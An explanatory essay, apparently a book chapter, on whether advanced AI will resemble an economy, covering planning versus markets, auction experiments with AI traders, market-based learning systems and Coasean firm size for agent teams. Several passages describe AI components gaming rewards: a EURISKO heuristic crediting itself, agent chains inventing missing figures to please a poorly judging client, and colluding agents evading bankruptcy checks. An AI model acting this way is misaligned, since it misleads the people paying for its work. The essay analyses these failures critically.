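Fixed costs cause trouble for both planners and markets. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew no matter how few passengers it carries, and linear programming cannot represent this. Shalizi notes that no general method solves such problems efficiently, but also that fixed costs undermine the theorems used to show that markets find the best outcome. Industries with large fixed costs tend towards monopoly, and an economy of AI services would have this problem from the start because training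 is a large fixed cost.

Planners would also have to decide what to aim for, which faster computers can't do for them. A plan needs relative weights for everything the economy might produce, down to how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy. A company can use profit to decide, but an economy as a whole can't, because profit is a claim on what other people produce. Someone would have to choose the weights, and people disagree about them. Markets have this problem too, because they weight each person's wants by how much money that person can spend. Shalizi finds the results repugnant when incomes are very unequal.

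AI might do more to change the problem of getting honest, detailed information to the planner. Hayek assumed that a central office would work from statistics. A company that runs ten thousand AI agents can instead give a planner the raw records of everything they read and write. If the agents simply carry out the company's instructions, they have no commercial reason to exaggerate what they need. The company can also use its own profit as the plan's goal. Shalizi accepted that planning works within limited domains like this, and expected those domains to grow with computing power.

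Separate companies, by contrast, can each gain by misreporting their costs or capacity. Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for people who lie to planners. A more intelligent planner might catch some of the lies, but the liars would be more intelligent too. The case for prices is therefore much stronger between owners than among the agents of a single owner.

A computer experiment can easily hide this difficulty. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, examined a benchmark that compares a planner with markets in simulated economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The benchmark's score combined unmet demand, inequality, environmental damage and other losses, so lower was better. The planner averaged 0.10 and the ordinary market 0.31. But the planner, unlike the firms, could use a table of what every sector needed from every other. In a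 typical simulation, about 41% of the sectors had no firm, and the program fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. Fernández Salguero points out all of this and does not conclude that planning is superior. Hayek's complaint about economists who assumed that one mind had all the data applies almost word for word to this benchmark.

### What happens when software trades

When Miller and Drexler asked whether programs were competent enough to trade, they could already cite some that did about as well as people in simple auctions. Soon afterwards, Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder found that traders in such auctions needed hardly any ability.

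Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes an experiment that came out of a course he taught at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Economic theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and the students' prices soon settled near there. Sunder and Gode then ran the same market with twelve copies of a program whose strategy took one line of code. As a seller, it asked for a random price between its cost and $200. As a buyer, it bid a random amount between zero and what the item was worth to it. The programs had no memory and learned nothing. They still captured around 99% of the possible gains from trade, practically the same as the students, and Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

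The rules of the auction largely explain this. High bids and low asks get priority, so the traders with the most to gain usually find each other. A buyer who values the item much less than the others rarely outbids them, and little is lost if a buyer who values it only slightly less does. Repeated bidding also helps. In Sunder's calculations, the share of the gains that random traders can expect to capture in the worst case rises from 50% with one round of bidding to 81% with further rounds.

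Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, make two objections. They show that prices among the random traders never really converge, and that in a typical trading period they varied about five times as much as prices among people. They also argue that avoiding losses is a form of rationality in the traders and cannot be a rule of the market, because the organisers don't know what the item is worth to each buyer. When Gode and Sunder let the random traders trade at a loss, the market stopped being efficient.

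Both objections seem right, and the one about prices matters more for software. The random traders got the goods to roughly the right buyers, but they did not produce prices that anyone else could rely on. A program that used such prices to decide whether to store a result would keep reversing that decision.

Much more capable traders can do worse. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in double auctions with three buyers and three sellers, and told each agent to maximise its own gain. Each agent named one price and could not revise it. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, until the auction reached a pair whose bid was below the ask and stopped.

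The researchers ran 30 such markets, giving the agents different amounts of information. In one version, the agents learned how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they also learned everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade the agents captured.

| Model used for all six agents | With rankings only | With exact values and costs |
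|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auction still matched suitable buyers with suitable sellers. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the gains would have stayed above 99% if every profitable match had led to a trade. But the agents had started holding out for too much of the gain. Suppose an item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. A seller who knows about the 80 might ask for 70, and a buyer who knows about the 40 might bid 50. Each is trying to get most of the gain of 40, but the bid is below the asking price, so they don't trade and neither gains anything. With more rounds they could have backed down, so a single-round auction probably exaggerates the harm. In all six pairings of different models, the agents also did better with rankings alone,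 by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

Exact information was more useful when the agents had more possible trades to consider. In another experiment, two agents swapped goods from their stocks. With ten kinds of goods, knowing the other agent's exact values helped nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1 achieved 80.4% of the possible gains, up from 63.8%. There were so many possible swaps that the agents needed the detail to find good ones. With only two kinds of goods, the results were mixed. Exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 but hurt GPT-6 Sol.

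When a buyer and a seller bargained over a single item, disclosing more information could lead to more deals but less equal ones. GPT-5.1 agents limited to four messages reached agreement 93% of the time when they had exact figures, compared with 70% when they knew only whether a profitable deal existed. But their average fairness score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, on a scale where an even split scores 1. A deal that scored 0.24 would give one side about 94% of the gain.

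Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator that had to find the exchange with the largest total gain that both agents would accept. The outcomes were close to the best possible, on the same markets where agents who negotiated directly had done better with rankings than with exact values. Full information was harmful mainly when the other side had it. The mediator is in effect a small central planner, and it worked well, but the researchers supplied it with the true values. Agents who had to report their own values might have misstated them to get a better deal.

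These experiments made every trader name a price or respond to one. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) gave AI agents more freedom. It placed 100 of them in a simulated town modelled on the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 registered places of business. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and the program tracked every rupee. Some agents owned businesses and could change the prices and wages there.

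The researchers compared simulations with few tourists and simulations with twelve times as many, each lasting two simulated weeks. With more tourists, total business revenue was 4.62 times as high. One and a half times as many businesses made sales, and each of those took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. In both cases, owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus.

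In Hayek's account, a boom like this should raise prices, and businesses that wanted to serve more customers should bid up wages to attract workers. Here the extra money stayed with the businesses. When 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each in a separate test, they too kept most of the money, and still had about 97% of it almost 13 simulated days later. They spent an estimated 3% to 4% of the windfall, compared with the 20% to 50% that is typical of human households.

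The simulated town is weak evidence about what stronger agents would do. Most simulations used Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for the researchers to run themselves, and replacing it with another small model changed every outcome they measured. Two weeks is also a short time, and many human café owners would keep the same prices for that long. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they partly built the sticky prices into the simulation, and they did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would make a difference.

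The result does show that agents who can change prices may almost never do so. In a typical simulation, they used the price-setting tool for about 18 of roughly 28,000 actions. Hayek noted that prices work less well as they become more rigid. Drexler and Miller's processor auction avoids this problem because the price of each slice depends on the current bids, so nobody has to remember to update it.

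## Markets inside a single AI system

An auction can divide processor time among programs that can already do their tasks. Some researchers have also used auctions to train programs. In these designs, the traders are parts of one AI system, and the payments between them determine which parts survive.

### The bucket brigade

A system that solves a problem in many steps often learns only at the end whether it succeeded. Working out which steps helped is the *credit-assignment problem*, which Arthur Samuel faced in the 1950s with a program that played checkers. A capture may depend on a quiet move ten turns earlier, while several moves in between did nothing or made things worse. Rewarding every move equally would reinforce the bad ones, and rewarding only the capture would give no credit to the earlier move that made it possible.

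In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985), the computer scientist John Holland described a system of if-then rules in which each rule acts as a middleman. When several rules fit the current situation, each bids a small fraction of its accumulated wealth, and rules with more specific conditions bid more. The highest bidders act, pay their bids to the rules that set up the situation, and collect payment from the rules that act next. When the system succeeds, the rules active at that moment receive a payment from outside the system.

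Suppose three agents act one after another, with bids of 2, 5 and 8, and the world pays 10 for the result.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Third | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The first agent pays its bid of 2 to the system itself, because no agent acted before it. No agent needs a record of the whole sequence. An agent that leads the others into a dead end pays its bid, finds no buyer and loses money.

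Competition lowers these profits. If another agent can do the second job equally well, it can bid 6, win the auction and still make a profit of 2. If every agent has such rivals and the job always succeeds, bids rise towards 10 and profits shrink towards zero. Each bid then approximates the system's expected reward from that point on. For example, if the job succeeds only half the time, bids approach 5.

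Credit travels slowly in this scheme. The first success pays only the last rule to act, which can then bid more the next time and so pay more to the rule before it. A rule that acts n steps before the end waits about n repetitions for its reward. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout a plan such as "going home". This rule receives part of the final payoff and pays the rule that starts the plan, so the starting rule is rewarded the next time the system uses the plan.

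### Parasites in EURISKO

Trade can assign credit badly if the traders can create money. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO used ratings instead of money. It consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which created and evaluated others. Heuristics with high ratings for "interestingness" got more processing time. Miller and Drexler (1988) recount in *Comparative Ecology* that one heuristic reached the highest possible rating merely by listing itself as a creator of whatever heuristics did well.

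Lenat controlled such parasites partly by hand and partly by placing some of the judging heuristics where the program could not alter them. Miller and Drexler objected that this works only if every judge is protected, which leaves much of the program unable to improve. A ban on self-reward would not be enough either. If a judge already rates a heuristic highly, that heuristic does better by passing some of its resources back to the judge, because this gives the judge more influence without changing its rating.

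Miller and Drexler proposed instead a currency that no heuristic can create. Suppose two useless heuristics start with 20 credits each. They pay each other 5 credits a round for worthless services, and each spends 1 credit a round on processing. The payments cancel out, so both run out of credits after 20 rounds, however highly they rate each other. A loop like this lasts only while somebody outside it keeps paying. Miller and Drexler admit that a productive heuristic may do so by mistake, and expect competition to help eliminate such mistakes. Outside funders supply new money, and they pay only for end results.

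### The Hayek machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber tightened Holland's rules by letting agents choose their own bids and requiring their payments to conserve credit, according to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025). Eric Baum then went further with a learning program called the Hayek machine, described in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996).

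The market in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) rests on three conditions: everything has an owner, agents trade only voluntarily, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. To satisfy the first condition, each auction sells the entire problem to one agent, and only that agent may act on it and collect any reward. In Holland's scheme, by contrast, all the rules active at the moment of success shared the payoff, so a rule could profit by being active at the right time even if it did harm. Trade is voluntary because an owner can keep the problem by outbidding the other agents, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

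If these conditions hold and agents accept only profitable deals, a new agent can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world. The agents start as random code and make many bad deals, but those that keep making them go broke.

Each agent runs its program on a simulated copy of the problem and bids what it estimates the result is worth, up to its own wealth. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, give each copy its starting money and take about a tenth of its profits. Every agent pays a small tax on the computing it uses, and the system deletes agents whose wealth falls below their starting money.

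Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a block-stacking puzzle. It had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks, one at a time, among three more stacks. It received a reward only if the copy was complete when it signalled that it had finished. The puzzles were random, so memorising solutions was no use, and they grew larger as the machine improved.

The best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block stacks. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence, although only the last one received a reward from outside the system. The agents had divided the work, with a few clearing away wrong blocks, about a thousand specialising in stacking, and others announcing that the job was done. The competing methods, which included a neural network and programs bred by mutation and recombination, managed stacks of eight blocks at most.

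The agents used a built-in function that counted the blocks already in the right place. Without it, the machine reached stacks of about 50. The neural network reached eight with the same function and only four without it.

The experiments that broke the rules are more informative for anyone designing such a market. When the auction chose its winner by lottery, with higher bids only improving the odds, the machine never handled more than six blocks. When new agents arrived with money from outside, or a bug let agents create money, they survived on that money and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When the tax was too high, the economy collapsed, leaving more or less random agents. These results come from a single family of programs, but they match what Miller and Drexler had predicted.

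The machine was much worse at Rubik's cube. It got about halfway and then stopped improving, because each further step needed longer code than random mutation was likely to find. The market could reward a useful agent only after some other process had produced it.

### Agents without rivals

Baum had noticed that each agent should ideally bid the total reward the system can expect if that agent acts next and the best agents follow. But according to *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), nobody had proved that self-interested agents would settle on such bids.

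An agent without rivals has good reason to bid less. If the third agent in the earlier chain has no competition, it can bid 1 instead of 8 and make a profit of 9. The second agent then pays 5 but receives only 1, so it eventually goes broke and the chain stops working. In tests by Chang and colleagues, agents without rivals did learn to bid close to zero when winners paid their own bids.

Charging the winner the second-highest bid, as in the processor auction, removes this incentive but creates another problem. Suppose the top two bids are 9 and 4. The winner pays 4, but if the previous owner receives the full winning bid of 9, no one pays the other 5. The winner could have bid 90 and still paid 4, so prices can form bubbles that have no connection with the reward. In one test, the system had to move right along a row of positions to reach a goal, but such bubbles led the agent for moving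 left to outbid the agent for moving right.

The solution was to give every agent an identical copy to bid against. Two copies value the problem equally, so the top two bids should match. When they do, the winner pays exactly what the previous owner receives. Chang and colleagues proved that, with these copies, the ideal bids are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its bids while the others keep theirs. The proof does not guarantee that the agents will learn those bids.

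In practice the copies' bids varied randomly, so the most successful version also passed on only what the winner had paid. This version worked on small problems. For example, the agents learned to turn and shift images of handwritten digits until a separate program could read them, and earned an average reward of 0.933 out of a possible 1.

### Economy of Minds

Language models start out competent and can rewrite their own instructions sensibly, so they can supply what the Hayek machine lacked. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) run a bucket brigade among agents that all use the same language model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each prompt describes when the agent should wake up and what it should do.

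At each step, every agent checks whether its wake-up condition fits the situation. The highest bidder among those that wake acts next, so no orchestrator assigns the work. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. At the end of the task, the last agent to act receives a reward that depends on the outcome. All agents pay rent from time to time, and those that run out of money are removed. The system then creates new agents, some by varying the prompts of rich agents and others by correcting the prompts of failed ones.

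A new agent bids slightly more than its strongest rival, which guarantees it one trial, and its bid never changes. An agent that bids more than its work brings in goes broke. One that bids too low makes a profit, and the system tends to copy it. The copy bids slightly more and takes over the original's work. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the bids, but fixed bids worked better.

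This design relaxes one of Baum's rules, because new agents receive starting money that does not come out of a parent's wealth. The agent that acts just before a newcomer can therefore collect a windfall. The training procedure limits this by deleting any agent that goes bankrupt during a task, restoring the other agents' wealth and running the task again.

The researchers deliberately restricted their agents. In mathematics each agent could write only a short passage, and in finance each had only one tool. The researchers compared the trained economies with methods that mostly had no such restrictions.

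| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Competition mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 45.1% | 44.3% for one unrestricted agent |
| Questions about company filings | 60.0% | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent, 50.0% for two methods with several agents |
| Open-ended scientific research questions | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best for self-improving agents |
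| Fitting a neural network to a chip (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent, 80.2 for a specialised method |
| Cost of sending data between cloud providers (lower is better) | $673 on average, $657 at best | $930 for a program-evolving agent |

The mathematics result is weaker than the headline 57.0% suggests, because the average Llama economy did worse than one unrestricted agent. It still scored far above the 15.9% that the same restricted agents managed before training. The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so the lead in finance over the next-best methods is two questions. The chip and cloud results are more convincing, because a simulator measured the outcome directly and the economy also beat methods built for such searches.

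Further tests on the finance task suggest that the auctions matter less than how the population of agents changes. The full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without auctions, a difference of about one question. The average fell to 26.0% without corrected versions of failed agents, and to 33.5% without variations on successful ones.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist would take over by adding an agent with all four finance tools. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while some groups of specialists grew to five to eight agents. The generalist's prompt had filled up with broad precautions, whereas each specialist's prompt dealt with mistakes typical of one tool. This is some evidence that specialised roles can survive competition from a generalist, but little evidence about specialised models, because every agent ran on the same model.

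One specialist could also make another unnecessary. An early success on a scientific problem took ten steps, with a verifier repeatedly checking an executor's work. A later success on a different problem took three. By then the executor's prompt included many of the verifier's checks, and the verifier no longer ran.

### What the final payment has to measure

Every payment in the chain depends on the final one. A program can check exactly whether blocks are stacked correctly, but many jobs have no such test. Suppose a client pays 10 for any report that looks convincing. If a figure is missing, an agent that leaves the gap finds no buyer, while one that invents the figure can sell the report on for 8. That agent's suppliers profit too, so the market trains the whole chain to exploit the client's poor judgement. Conserving the currency doesn't prevent this, because the client pays willingly.

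Agents can also cheat each other even when the final payment is accurate. If one hides an error and sells work worth 2 for 8, the buyer loses 6. Miller and Drexler expected such fraud to be profitable at first, until wary buyers displaced careless ones. This requires buyers who can recognise bad work, or who at least deal with the same seller often enough to learn. Bankruptcy removes an agent only after the losses have occurred, which is acceptable while the system practises on puzzles but much less so once it handles somebody's savings.

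A group of cheating agents may last longer than one cheating alone. Qi and colleagues prove that, under fairly stable conditions, an agent that always bids more than its work brings in will eventually go broke. When agents collude, however, payments among them cancel out, so the group can survive and even become a monopoly if it takes in at least as much from outsiders as it pays them. Bankruptcy therefore protects against collusion only if whoever pays the final reward can tell when the group hasn't earned it.

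## Firms and markets: when to give orders and when to trade

In most systems that combine several AI agents, an orchestrator splits up the job and tells the other agents, usually copies of one model, what to do. Unlike in the Hayek machine, no agent pays another. Most people in a human economy also spend the working day following instructions instead of trading, and economists' explanation for this carries over fairly well to software.

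### Coase's question

Economists in the 1930s described an economy coordinated by prices, in which a resource moves to another use if it earns more there. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that within a company, a worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager ordered it. He asked why companies exist if prices can coordinate everything.

Coase answered that using prices has a cost. A buyer has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each deal. The owner of the pastry shop could hire somebody new for every batch of dough, but would spend the morning haggling. One employment contract replaces all those deals. It also helps when the owner can't list in January the jobs that will need doing in June, because the assistant agrees to follow instructions, within limits, in return for a wage.

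Economists now call these expenses *transaction costs*, which also include the cost of checking the work and enforcing the deal. Firms avoid these costs, yet one big firm doesn't produce everything. Coase thought this was because each extra activity becomes more expensive to organise as a firm grows, and because its managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials, especially when the activities are far apart or very different. A firm therefore stops growing when organising one more transaction would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

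The dispute between Hayek and the socialists looks different once we recognise that every company is a small planned economy. Coase noted that firms, unlike state planning, arise voluntarily wherever planning is cheaper than trade, so a competitive economy contains an "optimum" amount of planning.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, estimated in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) that roughly 80% of American economic activity takes place inside organisations. He argued in *Organizations and Markets* (1991) that "organizational economy" is a better name for a modern economy than "market economy". In a passage that the blog Conversable Economist reprinted in *some ruminations from mars on organizations and informal jobs* (2020), Simon imagines a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor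 would see mostly green over both the United States and the Soviet Union.

Simon also thought that transaction costs alone could not explain how organisations behave. He stressed authority, as well as identification, in which employees come to treat the organisation's aims as their own. A company has to cultivate identification in its employees, but copies of one AI model might have it from the start if training gives them the intended aims.

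So even if advanced AI does come to resemble an economy, its agents may not do much trading.

### A rule for AI systems

By Coase's reasoning, a company should outsource a task when the saving exceeds the extra cost of specifying, checking and paying for it.

Suppose a company's own agent can translate a contract for $2.00 of computing, and an outside agent charges $1.20. Dealing with the outside agent costs another 70 cents: 10 to specify the job, 50 to check the result and 10 to pay. Instructing and checking the company's own agent costs only 30 cents, because it already has the company's files and has no reason to pad the bill. The job costs $2.30 in-house and $1.90 outside, so the company should hire the outside agent.

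Translating a short email might cost 20 cents in-house and 12 cents outside, before overheads. The outsider is still 40% cheaper, but the same overheads bring the totals to 50 cents in-house and 82 cents outside. At these rates, trading saves money only on jobs that would use more than $1.00 of the company's own computing. The company could instead send twenty emails in one order, which would cost $3.10 outside and $4.30 in-house if checking the batch cost no more than checking a single email. That might be true of a spot check, but a careful reading would cost more for twenty emails than for one.

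In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler applied Coase to software and expected transactions to fall into three ranges by size. For the smallest, even keeping accounts uses more resources than it saves, so the programmer should decide in advance how they are handled. For somewhat larger ones, negotiation still has too much overhead, but a record of costs helps whoever does the planning. Only large transactions justify a real market. Miller and Drexler therefore expected small programs to combine into "firms" with low-overhead rules for dividing their income, and competition to determine the best size for each firm.

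### Why software markets did not spread

Miller and Drexler also gave reasons why nobody had built agoric systems by 1988. One was that small systems gained too little from trade to justify the bookkeeping. Another was that better programming tools let one person, or a few people who trusted one another, write ever larger programs without a market. They also suspected a cultural cause, because the big research networks served universities and governments, where people who wrote useful software earned a reputation instead of a fee. They expected markets to become worthwhile as systems grew.

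Systems have since grown enormously, but programs still rarely pay their own subroutines. The better explanation is that prices add little when one owner controls all the parts, as with a company's own AI agents.

Trade can make such a system worse. The translation service described earlier turned down a worthwhile job because the only dictionary cost 3 credits to use, although supplying it cost almost nothing. The service might respond by storing its own copies of past entries, which wastes memory. A programmer who owned both programs would merge them and drop the charge. But the merged program would still have the only dictionary and could overcharge its own customers, so the programmer would have a reason to merge it with them too. Repeated merging would eventually turn the whole market into one firm, but in practice it stops when the remaining programs belong to other owners or the combined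 program becomes too hard to manage.

There were also more mundane obstacles. Programs that handle money need far better security than other programs. Online payments often carried a fixed fee of around 30 cents, which ruled out sales worth a fraction of a cent. Programmers were also expensive relative to computing. A programmer might need weeks to write software that constantly looked for the cheapest supplier of computing, but could choose a decent supplier by hand in an afternoon.

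Language models have weakened the last of these obstacles, because they write such software cheaply. They have not changed who owns what.

Miller and Drexler argued that suppliers should charge for each use of a program, not for each copy. A version of this now exists between companies. Cloud companies rent out computing by the second, and AI companies charge by the token. Software is coordinated by markets between companies and mostly by planning within them, much as Coase would have expected.

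### What teams of agents gain and lose

If most groups of agents are firms, their designers have to decide how large to make them. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests studying this as economists study growing companies, by comparing designs that differ by one agent and asking whether the extra agent is worth its cost.

The most systematic measurements come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A single agent got the same tools and instructions as a team, and extra rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone. There were four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and had their answers joined by a program, agents directed by an orchestrator, agents that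 debated as equals, and agents that had an orchestrator but also debated to some extent. None of the teams used prices, so the experiment compares ways of running a firm and does not test firms against markets.

| Type of task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (orchestrator) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (debate) |
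| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (debate) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (orchestrator and debate) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (separate agents) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (orchestrator and debate) |

Teams did best at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent could study regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, which involved crafting objects from materials, the steps had to happen in order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. In one example, an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to do the crafting, although only the third was necessary. When the agents worked separately, they succeeded at just 17.0% of these tasks.

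Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, which is practically no difference. Teams with an orchestrator had almost the same overall success rate as a single agent, but needed 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for the single agent.

The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve that gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team exceeds three or four agents. This is close to Coase's first limit on the size of firms, even though the agents are copies of one another. The exact number is less certain, because performance peaked at seven agents in a separate test with an older Google model.

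*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in app development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, while total use kept rising as teams grew. These figures measure effort, though, and a team that uses fewer tokens per agent may still build a worse app.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, better models would need teams less for any given task. The table fits this rule only loosely. Debate improved the office tasks even though one agent scored 62.9% on them, and an orchestrator made the command-line tasks worse even though one agent scored 34.4%. The statistical support also weakens once the analysis accounts for the small number of task types. There were only six, and two of them used just 20 examples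 per combination. The strongest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind those of late 2026, so the finding about which tasks divide well will probably hold for longer than the 45% threshold.

The same goes for the paper's most striking number, that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures. Separate agents failed 63.0% of tasks and a single agent failed 53.4%, so separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as often. An orchestrator that checks the work is useful, but much less so than one would expect from the amplification figures.

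At least on the web research tasks, the quality of the workers mattered more than the quality of the orchestrator. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models, teams with strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. This result bears on the patchwork hypothesis, in which a better orchestrator might suddenly give a network general capability.

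### Smaller firms or larger ones

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from the market side of Coase's comparison. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring suppliers have always taken human labour, and AI agents could do all of it for very little money. An agent can request dozens of quotes at once, choose one and keep checking that the supplier delivers. The chapter predicts big shifts in what companies make for themselves and what they buy, but it does not claim that every shift will be towards buying. It also warns of new problems, such as congestion and deliberately confusing prices. In the extreme case, hiring a stranger for a five-minute job would cost almost nothing, so companies would have little reason to keep workers or agents of their own, and networks of short contracts would replace firms.

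In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh argue that the obstacles to ever larger firms seem to apply to humans and not to AI. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words. Most also dislike work, so they need supervision. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers could in principle build them not to shirk. A large firm would also learn faster, because what one agent learns from its work can improve every copy.

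Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split as it becomes cheaper to keep different abilities within one firm. At some point the economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few huge ones that operate across many industries. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm does not necessarily have market power, since it may face other large firms in each industry.

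The argument for huge firms has two weak points. It depends on agents reliably pursuing the firm's aims, but Hadfield and Koh themselves say that designers cannot be sure what an AI agent is optimising, so the firm still has to pay for supervision. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand human managers misjudge demand, some will guess too high and others too low, but a thousand copies of one manager may all be wrong in the same direction. Coase's second limit on firm size, mistakes by management, could therefore become more serious.

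The limit on communication is harder to judge. The rapid growth in turns that Kim and colleagues measured is evidence against very large teams, but their agents could communicate only in words. The researchers note that models might one day share their internal states directly, which could make coordination much more efficient.

Cheaper communication helps both firms and markets, so it doesn't by itself favour either. Coase noted that the telephone made it easier both to run a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier. He concluded that such an invention makes firms larger or smaller depending on whether it reduces the cost of managing or the cost of trading more.

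In the translation example, dealing with an outsider cost 70 cents and using the company's own agent cost 30, so the difference was 40 cents and trading was worthwhile for jobs above $1.00. Suppose AI cuts these costs to 10 cents and 6 cents. The difference falls to 4 cents, and trading is worthwhile for any job above 10 cents. If the outsider's work remains hard to check, however, the costs might fall only to 62 cents and 2 cents. The difference then grows to 60 cents, and trading is worthwhile only for jobs above $1.50. The firm therefore shrinks in the first case and grows in the second, even though both costs fall in each.

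The choice between trading and giving orders therefore depends largely on how well the work can be checked. Trade should spread first to jobs whose results can be tested easily and reliably, such as writing proofs that a computer can verify. Companies will probably keep work in-house when its faults take months to show.

To test which prediction is right, one could measure the share of AI agents' work that passes from one owner to another, and track it as the agents improve. If markets are replacing firms, that share should rise, the smallest jobs worth buying should get smaller, and companies should do fewer kinds of work themselves. If firms are growing, the share should fall and companies should spread into more industries. Counting transactions would not be enough, because firms and market transactions can grow together. Simon noted that poor rural areas have both smaller firms and fewer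 market transactions than rich countries. Counting employees would be worse, since a company with ten people might run ten thousand agents.

The measurement also has to allow for rented models. A company that pays an AI laboratory by the token is buying from an outsider, but it tells the model what to do from one minute to the next. Coase distinguished employees from contractors by the employer's right to direct the work. By that test, a rented model works inside the company that instructs it, even though another company owns it. A job should count as trade only if the supplier agrees to deliver a result and decides how to produce it.

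## AI agents that bargain for people

If advanced AI comes to resemble an economy, people will be its final customers, and their wants will create the demand. An AI agent that buys a bicycle for someone has to learn what they want, get a budget and some limits from them, find sellers, bargain and report back. If it misunderstands the person, every AI system further down the supply chain may work efficiently to provide something the person doesn't want.

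### Learning what someone wants

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent can learn from a short conversation. Staff in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude what they like to read in a chat of about five minutes. Each person's Claude agent then bargained with the other agents to swap the book for one its user would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs.

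Ten books make 45 pairs, and an average agent ranked about 27 correctly, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It is still too little to rely on when spending someone's money, although some of the errors were probably harmless, since people often barely care which of two books ranks higher. The agents traded well once trading began. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

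An agent could learn more about what its user wants by asking more questions, but the time people spend answering is a transaction cost. It could study the user's past purchases instead, but those include things the user regrets buying. Even an agent that knows someone's taste may not know what they already own. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an earlier experiment in which agents bought and sold employees' belongings, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

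A budget limits the damage from such mistakes, but it can also weaken the agent's position. Each agent in Project Deal had $100 to spend. An agent buying a bike for a participant named Rowan opened by announcing that it had up to $100 for the right one. A seller who knows this has little reason to start low. Rowan's agent paid $65 for a folding bike that needed repairs.

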